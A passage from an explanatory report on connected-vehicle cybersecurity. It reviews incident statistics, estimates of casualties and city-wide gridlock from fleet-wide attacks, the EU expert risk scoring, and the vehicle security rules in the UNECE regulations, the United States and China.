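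Ransom-related incidents made up 44 per cent of the 2025 total, or about 217, roughly double the 108 in 2024. Of all incidents, 68 per cent caused a data or privacy breach and 34 per cent disrupted a service or business, with some doing both. The total covers events as different as the attack on Jaguar Land Rover and the leak of a customer list. Upstream attributed 71 per cent of the incidents to malicious attackers.

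Upstream's figures for scale need the most care. It classes 20 per cent of incidents as "massive-scale" and says that 61 per cent had the potential to affect thousands to millions of "mobility assets". The second figure rests on judgements about how many vehicles, devices or accounts an attack might have reached, which is generally far more than attackers interfered with. The massive-scale share rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 19 per cent in 2024, according to WardsAuto, and has hardly changed since.

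Cost estimates fit the pattern in the types of incident. VicOne's *Shifting Gears for 2025*, from another company that sells vehicle security, estimates that cyberattacks cost the industry $22.5 billion in 2024, $20.0 billion of it from leaked data. It puts ransomware damage at $538 million, about a fifth of The Star's figure for the single attack on Jaguar Land Rover a year later. The sources may count costs differently, and the comparison mostly shows how much one severe attack can change an annual total.

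The flaw counts include many weaknesses that nobody has used, and the incident counts include many attacks that had nothing to do with vehicles, so neither measures how often attackers interfere with vehicles in use. Individual cases such as Delta and Intoxalock are more informative, but only a handful are public.

### What a clean record proves

Trend Micro, a security company, said that the notable demonstrations of 2023 took place under controlled conditions, with no known exploits in the wild. There have been several stoppages in the three years since, but still no known attack on a fleet that killed or injured dozens of people.

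Suppose such attacks happened at random, at a constant average rate of *r* a year. The probability of seeing none in *T* years would be e^(−*rT*). For ten years, roughly the time since the Jeep recall, that probability is 5 per cent when *r* is 0.3. A decade without an attack is therefore good evidence against a rate of one every three years or more often. But if the rate were one every twenty years, there would still be a 61 per cent chance of a decade without any. We cannot distinguish that rate from zero using the record, even though one mass-casualty attack every twenty years would be serious.

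The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. Ten years ago, fleets were smaller, fewer cars could receive updates to their driving functions, and there were hardly any driverless taxis. The early years of the record are therefore less informative about the present than the later ones. The record's implications for the future depend on why it is clean, and there are at least four possible reasons.

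**Difficulty** is the explanation that public tests support best. None of the tests combined access to a fleet with control of driving, except Kaspersky's audit, which outsiders cannot check. The attacks on fleets in use did not combine them either, with the possible exception of Delta, if engines really did stop on the road. In Texas, the attacker could disable starters and sound horns because the system offered those commands. Carscoops argues that shut-down fleets and stolen data are more realistic threats than hijacked cars, and the incidents so far support this.

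Lack of motive probably explains much of why attackers have not caused mass casualties through connected fleets. Criminals who break into a car company can demand a ransom or sell its data, while causing a crash would bring them no money and far more attention from the police. States may have the skill, but killing civilians in another country could lead to war, so a state that had access might prefer to keep it secret. Terrorists do want casualties, but they have had simpler ways to use vehicles. In 2016 a man killed 86 people in Nice by driving a lorry into a crowd. Motives can change much faster than a fleet can be redesigned, for example at the start of a war.

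**Good defence.** Server security is unlikely to explain the industry's clean record, since Curry and his friends got into many of the servers and the Volkswagen data was open to anyone for months. Gateways, signed software and limits inside the car could more plausibly explain why intruders who reached the servers did not affect driving, but so could the fact that hardly any intruder is known to have tried. Authorised testers could distinguish between these explanations by trying to reach a test car's brakes from a backend and publishing the result even if they fail.

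Ethical hackers found the Volkswagen leak, and researchers reported the flaws at Spireon, Kia and Subaru. As far as anyone knows, no attacker found them first, which was lucky. Researchers keep finding serious flaws at the same rate each year at Pwn2Own Automotive, so there are probably others that nobody has reported, and the owners of those vehicles depend on whoever finds the next one to report it rather than exploit it.

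Some attacks may also be missing from the record. Miller said the Jeep attack left almost no forensic traces, and the Texas dealership mistook sabotage for mechanical trouble. An attacker who caused a single crash might therefore go undetected. Dozens of crashes in cars of the same make on the same day would be much harder to hide, so the record is far more reliable for mass-casualty attacks than for attacks on individuals.

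These explanations are compatible, and an attack requires someone with both the skill and the wish to kill. If few people have the skill and few of those want to kill, a long time can pass without such an attack even though neither barrier is very strong. Attacks would then become more likely if anything gave the skill to more people, because some of them would already want to kill.

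## Estimates of how many people could be hurt

No known attack on a connected fleet has caused mass casualties, so nobody can say from experience how many people such an attack would hurt. A few groups have tried to estimate the harm in other ways. A campaign group estimated deaths by multiplying a series of assumed figures, physicists simulated a city full of stalled cars, and experts from EU governments scored a list of risks.

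The most alarming figure comes from Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University who led the work on Uptane. NYU's *Experts Warn* quotes him as saying that any nation able to launch a cyberattack "could kill millions of civilians by hacking cars". According to Ellson (2017), in *Hackers could take control of cars and kill millions, ministers warned*, he also thought deaths were inevitable within five years if carmakers did not fix the flaws. No public authority attributed a death to a remote attack in those five years, but this does not prove him wrong, because his forecast was conditional and carmakers did fix many flaws. The figure of "millions" describes what a hostile state might be capable of and is not an estimate for any particular attack.

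### An estimate of deaths

The best-known estimate is about 3,000 deaths, roughly the toll of the attacks of 11 September 2001. It comes from *Kill Switch*, which the Californian campaign group Consumer Watchdog published in July 2019. The group worked for five months with engineers and technologists from the car industry, more than 20 of them according to Automotive Fleet's *Connected Cars Vulnerable to Mass Cyber Attacks* (2019). It did not name them because they could have lost their jobs, so outsiders cannot tell which systems they had worked on or whether they all agreed with the estimate.

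Consumer Watchdog asked carmakers to commit by the end of 2019 to fitting a 50-cent switch that would let owners disconnect their cars from the internet. It therefore had a reason to present a striking figure, though it published the steps it used to reach that figure.

The calculation assumes that malware spreads through vulnerable cars over weeks or months, infects 80 per cent of them, and then acts in all the infected cars at once. About 7 per cent of US vehicles are on the road in heavy traffic, and it assumes that 80 per cent of the infected cars among them crash. Ordinary US traffic has about one death for every 200 accidents. Together these figures give one death for about every 4,500 vulnerable cars.

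The headline figure is based on a higher death rate than that. Consumer Watchdog argues that crashes would be deadlier if attackers had disabled safety systems and if emergency services could not keep up, and considers it "reasonable to assume" that there could be as many as one death per 1,000 affected vehicles. It applies this rate to three million cars, roughly one leading manufacturer's annual US sales, which gives up to 3,000 deaths. It says the toll could be several times higher if several model years shared the flaw.

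So the most important step, a more than fourfold rise in the death rate, is a judgement with no data behind it. The calculation also switches from "vulnerable" to "affected" vehicles, and the total comes to 3,000 only if "affected" includes every car with the flaw, even those parked at home. It also counts each infected car that crashes as a separate accident, although many accidents involve two or more cars.

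Consumer Watchdog in effect assumes that the answers to the four questions about reach, control of driving, timing and duration are all yes. The public evidence is strongest on reach. Curry's group and others have repeatedly gained access to very large fleets since 2019. Consumer Watchdog itself relied on the Jeep research, in which Valasek and Miller found 2,695 vehicles with a similar vulnerability in one short scan of the mobile network. Consumer Watchdog thought that hacking all of them "would have been a trivial exercise", but nobody tried. The two researchers also described how malware might spread from one vehicle to another, but nobody tried that either. No public test supports the assumption that malware could infect 80 per cent of a fleet over several weeks without the manufacturer noticing.

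The evidence that attackers could control the cars is weaker. Consumer Watchdog treats access to a car's internal network as enough to disable its brakes, but Valasek and Miller could interfere with the Jeep's brakes remotely only at low speed. The group was right to doubt that gateways would solve the problem, since researchers from Keen and PlaxidityX got through the gateways they attacked. But each of those teams worked on one design. Three million cars from one manufacturer include many models with different control units, and Consumer Watchdog acknowledges that every demonstration up to 2019 had focused on a single vehicle.

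No good evidence supports the assumption that 80 per cent of the infected cars on the road would crash. After the faulty Jeep update in 2025, some cars lost power on highways, but no injuries were confirmed. This shows that a dangerous fault in a moving car doesn't always end in a collision. It doesn't show that 80 per cent is too high, because losing power is a milder emergency than the one Consumer Watchdog considered.

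Carmakers dismissed the estimate without offering another. *Report Warns Of Possible Mass Casualties From Automotive Cyberattacks* (Lawrence, 2019) quotes Gloria Bergquist of the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, who suggested that the group behind the estimate was seeking attention before the August security conferences in Las Vegas. She listed the industry's protective measures but did not address how the estimate was calculated. NHTSA did not respond to Lawrence's request for comment.

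The figure of 3,000 is best understood as an illustration of what would have to go wrong for thousands of people to die. The estimate is weak, but that is no reason to rule out mass casualties. A successful attack could kill far fewer people and still leave dozens dead or injured.

### Blocked roads and delayed ambulances

Physicists at the Georgia Institute of Technology and the company Multiscale Systems studied a less violent attack, in which many cars simply stop. *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2019) examines how this would affect the remaining traffic, but not how an attacker might achieve it.

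They began by simulating a three-lane road. The cars followed standard equations for keeping their distance and changing lanes, which reproduce how real traffic slows as a road fills up. After 100 simulated seconds, the researchers stopped a random selection of cars and let the others try to get past. Traffic came to a complete halt in about 85 per cent of the simulations and kept moving slowly in the rest. The simulations covered every case from no disabled cars to all of them, so the 85 per cent is not the chance that an attack would halt traffic.

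In the simulation, the road closed at once whenever stopped cars happened to line up across all the lanes, whereas an ordinary jam builds up gradually behind an obstacle. Physicists use the term percolation when scattered obstacles join into an unbroken barrier. This pattern allowed Vivek and colleagues to replace the simulation with a formula.

Suppose a road of length *L* has two lanes, with one stopped car at a random position in each. Another car cannot weave between them if they are less than a distance *s* apart along the road. The researchers set *s* at 14 metres, twice the space that a car takes up in dense traffic. The probability that the two cars block the road is then

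*q* = (*s*/*L*)(2 − *s*/*L*).

On a road with *m* lanes, one stopped car in each lane forms a barrier if every neighbouring pair is this close, which has probability *q*^(*m*−1). If each lane contains *n* stopped cars, there are *n*^*m* ways to pick one from each lane. The probability that at least one of these combinations blocks the road is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *q*^(*m*−1))^(*n*^*m*).

The formula matched the simulations very closely, even though it treats the combinations as independent and they are not quite, because the same car belongs to many of them. It also matched when the researchers took real car positions from a US government traffic survey and imagined some of the cars stopped. With six stopped cars per kilometre in each lane, a two-lane road has about a 60 per cent chance of being impassable.

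Vivek and colleagues then applied the formula to a map of Manhattan. They randomly marked each street as open or blocked, according to its calculated probability of being blocked, and checked which parts of the island a vehicle could still travel between. At about 13 stopped cars per kilometre of lane, the street network broke into separate pieces. That is about 10 per cent of the vehicles it would take to fill the island's streets bumper to bumper, or about 30 per cent of the vehicles on them in moderate traffic.

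Georgia Tech's *Hackers Could Use Connected Cars to Gridlock Whole Cities* (2019) reports that stalling 20 per cent of cars at rush hour would completely freeze traffic in Manhattan. Stalling 10 per cent would leave traffic moving slowly but keep emergency vehicles from getting through quickly. The percentages fall as traffic gets heavier, because the threshold is a number of stopped cars per kilometre.

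The four largest manufacturers each accounted for about 10 per cent of the vehicles registered in New York State. If one of them lost control of all its vehicles in heavy traffic, the study's model gives a probability of more than 40 per cent that the city would break up into disconnected areas. With two manufacturers, the probability is above 95 per cent. This scenario was hypothetical in 2019, because only about a fifth of the cars on US roads had a data link, by Consumer Watchdog's count, and manufacturers could not remotely stop the older cars without one. That share grows each year as connected cars replace older ones.

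None of these percentages refers to deaths. In the model, disabled cars stop without hitting anything or hurting their drivers. The study's closest measure to casualties is the number of street intersections from which a vehicle could still reach a hospital or fire station. Nearly all had access when few cars were disabled, but access fell sharply once the network broke up. Vivek and colleagues did not estimate how long ambulances would take, how many people would need one, or how many would die waiting.

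Some simplifications make the result look worse than a real stoppage might be. The formula counts every single-lane street as blocked as soon as any cars in the city are disabled, even if none are in that street. The model also covers only a single moment and leaves out tow trucks, police and drivers pushing cars to the kerb. It therefore cannot show whether the streets would be closed for twenty minutes or two days, which could matter more to a patient than how many streets were closed.

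Other omissions work in the opposite direction. Peter Yunker, who co-led the study, pointed out that traffic from blocked roads would spill into open ones, and that including this would probably lower the number of cars needed. The researchers also left out panic and crowds of people leaving their cars. *Cascading dynamic slowdowns around hacked vehicles*, a later conference abstract, calls the 20 per cent figure an upper bound and says that serious slowdowns might occur with fewer disabled cars. Silwal, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Cybersecurity Risks and Traffic Impact in Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a different attack, in which self-driving cars receive false information, but they too studied its effects on traffic.

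No event has been large enough to test the Manhattan result. In Vivek and colleagues' model, the island as a whole stayed well connected with fewer than about 2,500 disabled vehicles, although those vehicles could by chance block most of the streets in one neighbourhood. The researchers noted that New York had at most about 30 traffic accidents at any one time, far below that threshold. The hundred or so driverless taxis that stopped in Wuhan in 2026 were also too few to test the result.

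The physicists estimated that if 20 separate networks each served 5 per cent of a city's connected vehicles, a break-in at one of them would have less than a 10 per cent chance of splitting the city. An attacker would then need to break into several networks at the same time. This protection depends on the networks being truly separate, and they are not when several brands share a supplier or the same identity software, as in the cases that Curry and Shah described.

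### How EU experts scored the risks

The EU assessment covers a much wider range of attacks and does not estimate the number of deaths. The NIS Cooperation Group adopted it together with recommendations for technology supply chains (European Commission, *EU launches new toolbox to strengthen ICT supply chain security*, 2026). The Commission published both on 13 February 2026. Its *Toolbox to improve ICT supply chain security* (2026) describes the assessment as a comprehensive overview of the risks, their possible consequences and the measures needed.

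Member states first asked national experts from various sectors to identify the most relevant risks to connected and automated cars, vans, trucks and buses. The experts then assigned each risk an impact category and a likelihood category, and gave their reasons. Finally, delegates discussed the results at a workshop and in follow-up talks, and agreed on conclusions. The NIS Cooperation Group had used similar methods for mobile networks, telecommunications and electricity.

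The group identified 107 risks, almost all of them deliberate attacks. It rated the top 14 "critical" for impact and "medium" for likelihood, the highest combination in the data, so no risk was both critical and highly likely. The group chose this level as the point where the EU might need to act together and could no longer dismiss a risk as too improbable. It did not rank the 14 against each other.

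| Part of the system | Top risks |
|---|---|
| Automated driving | Attackers deceive the driving system; a hostile state alters it during training; attackers reach it through other vehicle systems |
| Vehicle control | Attackers disrupt driving through a radio link; make the battery overheat and burn; manipulate the control units |
| Communications | Attackers use the data link to reach other vehicle systems |
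| Sensors | Attackers reach other systems through the sensors; attackers reach the sensors through other systems |
| Charging | Attackers overcharge a battery, which could overheat and explode |
| Cloud and backend | Attackers hide a backdoor in a widely used open-source library; attackers manipulate an over-the-air update |
| High-risk suppliers | A hostile state pressures a vehicle manufacturer to manipulate its fleet; a hostile state pressures a major parts supplier to do so |

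The two supplier risks most clearly concern whole fleets. The assessment describes an attack through a coerced company as "not highly likely" and a "black swan", meaning a rare event with extreme effects. It says the consequences would be devastating, including the deaths of EU citizens, but does not estimate how many people would die or how many vehicles would be involved.

The research behind several of the other risks concerns one vehicle at a time. In 2020, for example, researchers used a false traffic sign on a digital billboard to make a car's driver-assistance system stop the car in the road. In 2025, others deceived the laser sensors of a vehicle 110 metres away that was travelling at 60 km/h. These tests show that automated driving systems can make dangerous mistakes, but the attackers needed equipment near the road. The experts considered it plausible that a state could tamper with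 the training of driving software, which could affect every vehicle that used it.

The assessment overstates Curry's 2022 research, citing it as showing that attackers could manipulate vehicle control systems through the backends of many manufacturers. Curry's group sent remote commands but did not report controlling the steering or brakes of a moving car. If the experts had the overstated claim in mind, they may have scored attackers' chances of using a backend to control how a car drives as higher than the public tests justify.

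The scores are also coarse. Both sensor risks are in the top group, yet the experts conclude that sensors are a less likely way into a vehicle, as long as they only pass on their data. Spying through vehicle data received a lower impact score because this collection already happens. One would expect that to raise the likelihood score, not lower the impact score, so the experts seem to have judged how much worse things could get.

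The group concludes that vehicle control and automated driving are particularly critical because attacks on them could kill people. It also considers communications and backends critical, because they are exposed to the public internet and attackers usually get in through them. It found that the rules for type approval, the official certification that a vehicle model needs before sale, address many of the top risks if companies apply them properly. The rules do not deal adequately with suppliers that a state can coerce, and the group recommends that the EU reduce its dependence on such suppliers.

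The group also worried about charging stations. It cited a survey in which only 12 per cent of 235 public fast-charging systems in four European countries used TLS, the standard encryption for internet connections. This figure is a measurement, unlike the scores, but it shows only that the stations were poorly protected, not how often an attacker could make a battery burn.

### Why there is no probability

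Estimating the risk requires both the chance of an attack in a given year and the number of people it would probably hurt. The published work mostly covers what happens after an attack succeeds. Consumer Watchdog assumes that millions of cars are already infected. Vivek and colleagues assume that the hacked cars have already stopped, so their figures of 40 and 95 per cent are the chances that a city's road network breaks up once an attack has succeeded. Georgia Tech stresses that these researchers are not cybersecurity experts and make no claim about how likely such an attack is.

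The EU experts considered likelihood, but "medium" could mean once in ten years or once in a thousand. The method for assigning these categories is in an internal document, so outsiders cannot convert them into rates. No one can add up the 14 risks either, because they overlap. For example, a coerced supplier might act through a malicious update, so several entries in the table may be parts of one attack.

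Consumer Watchdog's engineers accept that the chance of a massive attack might be low. They compare precautions to home insurance, which is sensible to buy even though most houses never burn down. The comparison supports taking cheap precautions, but insurers can set prices because they have records of many fires. No such records exist for fleet attacks, so it is harder to decide how much to spend.

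When the US Commerce Department assessed a rule on connected vehicles and foreign adversaries, it estimated the annual cost at $160 million to $250 million, according to the Government Accountability Office. The department described the benefits in words, including a reduced chance of "catastrophic attack". That may have been the most honest approach, but it means nobody can check whether the benefits exceed the costs.

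The three approaches share some evidence, so they do not independently confirm one another. All of them cite the 2015 Jeep demonstration, and Consumer Watchdog also cites the Manhattan study. They agree that control of many vehicles could be very dangerous, but this follows almost directly from assuming that an attacker has that control. Tests on vehicles and servers are still needed to determine how hard it is to obtain.

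Emergency exercises could provide better evidence on some of the missing steps. The NIS Cooperation Group recommends that the Commission base scenarios for such exercises on the risks the group identified. The exercises could measure how quickly a manufacturer notices that its fleet is behaving abnormally and how long blocked streets delay an ambulance.

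## What standards and laws require

Regulators require carmakers to guard against attacks even though there is no reliable estimate of the harm. The most widely used rules are Regulation 155 on cybersecurity and Regulation 156 on software updates, which the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted in 2020. The EU, Japan and other countries have made them part of type approval, so a manufacturer that does not meet them cannot sell the vehicle there. The United States has no type approval for cars and has concentrated on keeping out Chinese and Russian technology. China has its own mandatory standard.

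### Approving the company and the vehicle

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires a manufacturer to have its cybersecurity management system certified before it can get approval for a vehicle. This system is the company's set of procedures and responsibilities for dealing with attacks throughout a vehicle's life. The manufacturer has to show a national approval authority how it identifies risks, tests vehicles, keeps its risk assessments current, responds to attacks and manages its suppliers. It also signs a declaration that these processes exist and that it will maintain them. The authority, or a testing organisation working for it, then audits the system. The certificate lasts for at most three years.

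The manufacturer can then apply for approval of a vehicle type, which covers all vehicles with essentially the same electronics and external connections. It must first carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment that considers the individual parts, how they affect each other, and how they interact with outside systems such as the backend. It then protects the vehicle against the risks it finds and tests whether the protection works.

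The approval authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the vehicle's security measures, either alone or with the manufacturer. It concentrates on the risks rated high in the assessment. It must refuse approval if the manufacturer left out relevant threats, tested too little or supplied too little information. The Italian Type Approval Authority (2022) has separate procedures for auditing the company and for assessing and testing the vehicle.

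An approval from one EU country is valid in all of them, so a manufacturer could apply wherever the checks are easiest. To discourage this, each approval authority must use a shared database to describe its methods and minimum standards to the others at least 14 days before it first grants an approval using them. The other authorities can comment and can later examine the approvals.

### The threat catalogue

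Regulation 155 lists seven groups of threats that every risk assessment must cover. Most of the weaknesses that researchers and attackers have found in real vehicles and backends fit into one of these groups.

| Group | Example from the catalogue | A case that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Backend servers | An attack stops a server that vehicles rely on | The Delta outage in Russia |
| Communication channels | The vehicle receives malicious diagnostic messages | Steering and braking in the Jeep tests |
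| Update procedures | Someone alters the software before the update process begins | The SolarWinds backdoor, outside the car industry |
| Human mistakes | Staff do not follow security procedures | The login console that two car brands left unprotected |
| External connections | Someone misuses remote functions such as immobilisers | The access to Spireon's starter controls |
| Vehicle data and code | Someone extracts secret keys | The key shared by all KARR anti-theft units |
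| Design weaknesses | An unneeded internet port stays open | The Jeep's mobile connection |

Two further parts of the catalogue list protective measures, one for the vehicle and one for systems outside it, such as the backend. The manufacturer must apply the measures relevant to the risks it has found, or equally effective ones.

The catalogue makes it hard for a manufacturer to argue that it had never considered a kind of attack. But it lists kinds of weakness, so an assessment can cover "unauthorised internet access to the server" and still miss that one of the company's hundreds of web services does not check who sent a request. The regulation requires the authority to test a vehicle but does not explicitly require it to attack the backend, where one flaw can expose the whole fleet. It also does not limit how many vehicles a server may send commands to at once.

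### Approving the update process

Regulation 156 similarly requires the manufacturer to hold a certificate for its software update management system and renew it at least every three years. According to the NIS Cooperation Group, this system must include code signing, control of software versions, a way to return to an earlier version, and secure servers for sending updates.

Before each update, the manufacturer must work out whether the update would change anything the authority approved, such as braking performance. If so, the manufacturer must inform the authority, which may ask for further tests. The regulation provides an identification number for the approved software in each regulated system, so an inspector can see which version a vehicle should have. The manufacturer must also tell the user about the update, make sure the vehicle has enough power to complete it, and prevent driving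 during installation if that would be unsafe.

These rules make updates more orderly and make it harder for an outsider to introduce false software. But the manufacturer decides whether an update affects an approved system, and the authority does not routinely inspect the code.

### What the engineering standards add

The UN regulations set the results manufacturers must achieve and leave most of the engineering to them. Many companies follow ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 standard that VicOne's *UN R155 compliance* describes as the one widely used to meet Regulation 155. The regulation does not require the standard, but a footnote cites it as an example of what approval staff should know.

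The standard centers on a method for assessing risk. Engineers first identify what needs protection, such as the messages that apply the brakes, and rate the harm that tampering would cause. They then work out how an attacker could tamper with it and rate how feasible each route would be. They can base this rating on the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment the attack would require. The two ratings together give a risk value, and the company decides whether to remove, reduce, share or accept the risk. The standard also asks a carmaker and its suppliers to agree in writing on who is responsible for which security tasks. This addresses the mismatches between suppliers' software that Checkoway and colleagues found.

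The method is less suited to attacks on a fleet. In the standard's example scale, the highest rating for safety impact covers life-threatening or fatal injuries, so one death and a thousand deaths would receive the same rating unless the company added its own measure of scale. A feasibility rating can also become outdated if new tools reduce the time or expertise an attack needs. Regulation 155's requirement to keep the assessment current therefore matters as much as the original analysis.

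ISO 24089, published in 2023, is a similar standard for software updates. It covers the company's procedures, the servers, the vehicle's update functions, and how the company prepares each software package and manages a release across many vehicles. For example, engineers must determine which vehicles an update suits and what should happen if the installation fails. Like ISO/SAE 21434, the standard describes sound engineering practice but does not provide for an outsider to judge whether the new software is harmless.

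### After the sale, and older vehicles

A manufacturer's duties under Regulation 155 continue after it sells the vehicle. It must continually monitor its vehicles for attacks and new vulnerabilities, using the vehicles' data and logs, and report the results to the authority at least once a year. The vehicles must also record enough information for investigators to analyse an attack, which the Jeep did not do.

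When monitoring reveals a problem that needs a response, the manufacturer must deal with it "within a reasonable timeframe", which the regulation doesn't define in hours or days. A regulator might accept both Subaru's 16-hour repair and Kia's two-month one for a flaw that nobody is exploiting, but even 16 hours would be far too slow once an attack has begun.

If the manufacturer's reports or responses are inadequate, the authority can withdraw the company's certificate. The manufacturer can then lose its vehicle type approvals, which would stop the sale of new vehicles. This penalty is severe, so an authority may hesitate to use it. Withdrawing the certificate also does not by itself repair the vehicles already on the road.

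Regulation 155 covers cars, vans, trucks, buses, trailers and motorcycles with at least one electronic control unit, though countries can leave some of these out. In Britain, the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* excludes trailers from the cybersecurity rules. According to VicOne, the regulation has applied to new vehicle types in the EU since July 2022, to all new vehicles there since 7 July 2024, and to new types in Great Britain since 1 June 2026.

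The rules give some leeway to models designed before they existed. If a car, van, truck or bus type gained approval before 1 July 2024 and could not have been developed under a certified system, the manufacturer only has to show that it considered cybersecurity adequately during development. If a listed protective measure is technically impossible on the older design, the manufacturer can use a different one. Both exceptions still apply when the authority extends the approval, so a new vehicle can still have an electronic design that predates the rules.

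Cars sold before these dates do not need approval under the new rules. The average car on EU roads is about twelve years old, so the rules do not cover most cars in use today. Older cars are less likely to have a data link or to receive updates to their driving functions, which reduces the risk to the fleet as a whole. Cars built between roughly 2015 and 2024 are of most concern because they may have a data link, may receive such updates, and may stay in use into the 2040s.

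It is less clear how long the duty to monitor covered vehicles lasts. Under Regulation 155, the post-production period ends only when no vehicle of the type remains in operation. But GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle regulation, lists a document with questions for the UNECE working party about the legal basis for such duties after production stops and which authority they concern. ISO/SAE 21434 allows for security support to end and calls for companies to have a procedure for telling customers.

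Regulation 155 also leaves a gap for devices that dealers or owners add later, because only a vehicle manufacturer can obtain approval under it. Regulators would have no approval to withdraw from the maker of an anti-theft unit like KARR. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a general law on digital products, covers components sold separately from the vehicle, except spare parts. Its main requirements are due to apply from December 2027.

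### When the manufacturer is the threat

Every stage of type approval relies on the manufacturer. It writes the risk assessment, chooses the protection, tests it, monitors the fleet and reports on its own performance. This is reasonable when the manufacturer wants its vehicles to be secure, because it knows them better than anyone else. The NIS Cooperation Group objects that this arrangement gives too little protection if a government coerces the manufacturer. A manufacturer could pass every check honestly and come under pressure later.

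Regulation 155's catalogue of threats includes parts deliberately engineered to enable an attack, and the carmaker has to manage that risk. The regulation therefore offers some protection when an honest carmaker buys from a hostile supplier, but very little when the carmaker itself is being pressured.

The group attributes the problem to governments having created type approval mainly for traffic safety. Testing works for brakes because they behave the same way when no inspector is watching, which may not be true of software. The group also concludes that type-approval organisations lack the resources to deal with threats that may have government backing.

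The group mainly asks the European Commission and member states to reduce the use of high-risk suppliers, particularly for automated driving, communications, and control systems that can receive remote updates. It says member states should have laws that let them restrict or exclude such suppliers, should encourage companies to buy from several sources, and should share information about incidents. It also recommends that manufacturers make their cloud systems harder to break into, and calls for research into how attacks on charging stations could affect the electricity grid. It does not recommend that independent experts inspect updates before vehicles receive them.

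Neither these recommendations nor the supply-chain toolbox that accompanies the assessment is binding. In *Cybersecurity in the connected and autonomous vehicle supply chain* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke expects the assessment and the toolbox to influence what regulators, investors and business partners regard as good practice. Binding rules could come from the revised Cybersecurity Act, which the European Commission presented on 20 January 2026. The Commission links the toolbox to this act, which was still a proposal when Osborne Clarke published its analysis in March.

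EU law already covers some of what type approval leaves out. The NIS2 Directive, which sets security requirements for companies in important sectors, applies to vehicle manufacturing and charging-point operators. Charging operators must manage their cyber risks and report significant incidents. But the directive concerns the security of a company's own systems and does not provide for anyone to examine the software the company sends to vehicles.

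### The United States

Carmakers in the United States certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and they do not need government approval before selling a new model. None of these standards is a general cybersecurity standard, and NHTSA's 2022 cybersecurity guidance is voluntary. The agency's main legal power in this area is its authority over safety defects, which allows it to require a recall after someone has found a dangerous flaw. It used this authority to oversee the Jeep recall, but the authority does not make companies look for flaws before selling a car.

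The Commerce Department has gone further on foreign technology. In January 2025 its Bureau of Industry and Security restricted connected vehicles and components linked to China or Russia, on the grounds that those governments could compel companies to share data or allow remote access. The rule has three main parts:

- From model year 2027, companies with sufficient links to either country cannot sell new connected vehicles in the United States, even if they build them there.
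- From the same model year, other manufacturers cannot sell vehicles that use covered Chinese or Russian software for communications or automated driving.
- From model year 2030, importers cannot bring in communications hardware from companies with such links. For parts without a model year, the date is 1 January 2029.

The first two prohibitions already affect cars on sale. Importers and manufacturers must submit annual declarations that they comply, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. These declarations cover where the technology comes from, and companies do not have to show that the technology is secure.

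The rule covers the parts that connect a vehicle to the outside world and those that drive it automatically. According to Akin Gump's *Congress Introduces Legislation to Bolster Connected Vehicle Regulatory Regime*, it exempts some software, including open-source software and firmware (the basic programs built into devices). The rule applies to software in the vehicle, and Kia and Subaru are neither Chinese nor Russian, so it would not have prevented the intrusions into their backends. It defends against coercion and leaves ordinary security flaws to the voluntary guidance.

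The rule also applies only to vehicles under 10,001 pounds, or about 4.5 tonnes, so it leaves out heavy trucks and full-size buses. The Record's *US issues final rule barring Chinese, Russian connected car tech* attributes the exclusion to supply chain difficulties. The omission is important for mass-casualty risk because one bus can carry many people.

### The bill before Congress

A future administration could weaken or withdraw the Commerce Department's rule, and members of both parties want to put a similar ban into law. Senators Bernie Moreno and Elissa Slotkin introduced the *Connected Vehicle Security Act of 2026* in April 2026. The Senate's commerce committee approved it on 22 July, according to Roll Call's *Bill to ban certain Chinese cars approved by Senate panel* (2026).

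The bill then stalled over ownership. The version under discussion in September would have barred vehicles from companies with more than 15 per cent Chinese ownership (Cappelletti and Tang, 2026, *Senate punts bill to permanently ban Chinese cars until after midterm elections*). Chinese investors hold nearly 20 per cent of Mercedes-Benz, and Senator Rand Paul objected that the bill could unfairly include the company. Passive shareholders do not necessarily have access to a company's servers or signing keys, so an ownership limit is at best an indirect measure of who could control the vehicles.

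In early December the sponsors announced an agreement between the two chambers. The latest House text, described in EconoTimes' *Teamsters Endorse Connected-Vehicle Security Bill With House Review Possible* (2026), adds Iran and North Korea to the countries covered. Its hardware list includes telematics units, modems and certain electronic systems in electric vehicle batteries. The fine for a violation would be $1.5 million or five times the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The ban would expire after 15 years unless the Commerce Secretary certified that national security still required it.

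As of 5 December 2026, the bill is not law. The House may vote in the week of 7 December under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, and the Senate and the president would also have to approve the bill. Stumpf points out in *America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042* that the president has invited Chinese carmakers to build cars in the United States. The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill includes a narrower measure that would ban connected vehicles from adversary nations on military sites, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

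Support for the ban is a poor measure of how likely a mass-casualty attack is. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026), the sponsors talk mostly about jobs, subsidies and unfair competition, and the security threat they describe is data collection. EconoTimes reports that the Senate's findings also mention remote access or control. A ban would remove one route to such control for new vehicles, but lawmakers could support it for economic reasons even if they thought an attack very unlikely.

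### China

China's mandatory standard, GB 44495-2024, has applied to new vehicle types since 1 January 2026 and will apply to already approved types from January 2028. Like Regulation 155, it requires a cybersecurity management system and a risk assessment. It also sets technical requirements for external connections, communications, software updates and data, and specifies how to test them. A companion standard, GB 44496-2024, covers software updates.

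Fixed tests make it easier to compare manufacturers and harder for a manufacturer to pass with good paperwork alone. But manufacturers may design for the tests, while attackers look for weaknesses the tests don't cover. Regulation 155 is more flexible because it requires each manufacturer to consider the risks of its own design, but its results depend more on the judgement of the manufacturer and the authority.

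Chinese manufacturers also have to register updates with the industry ministry before releasing them. This gives the government a record of changes to vehicles in use, which would help investigators after an incident. But registration does not show that the code is harmless, and it is unlikely to reassure foreign governments worried about pressure from the Chinese state.

### Whether the rules work

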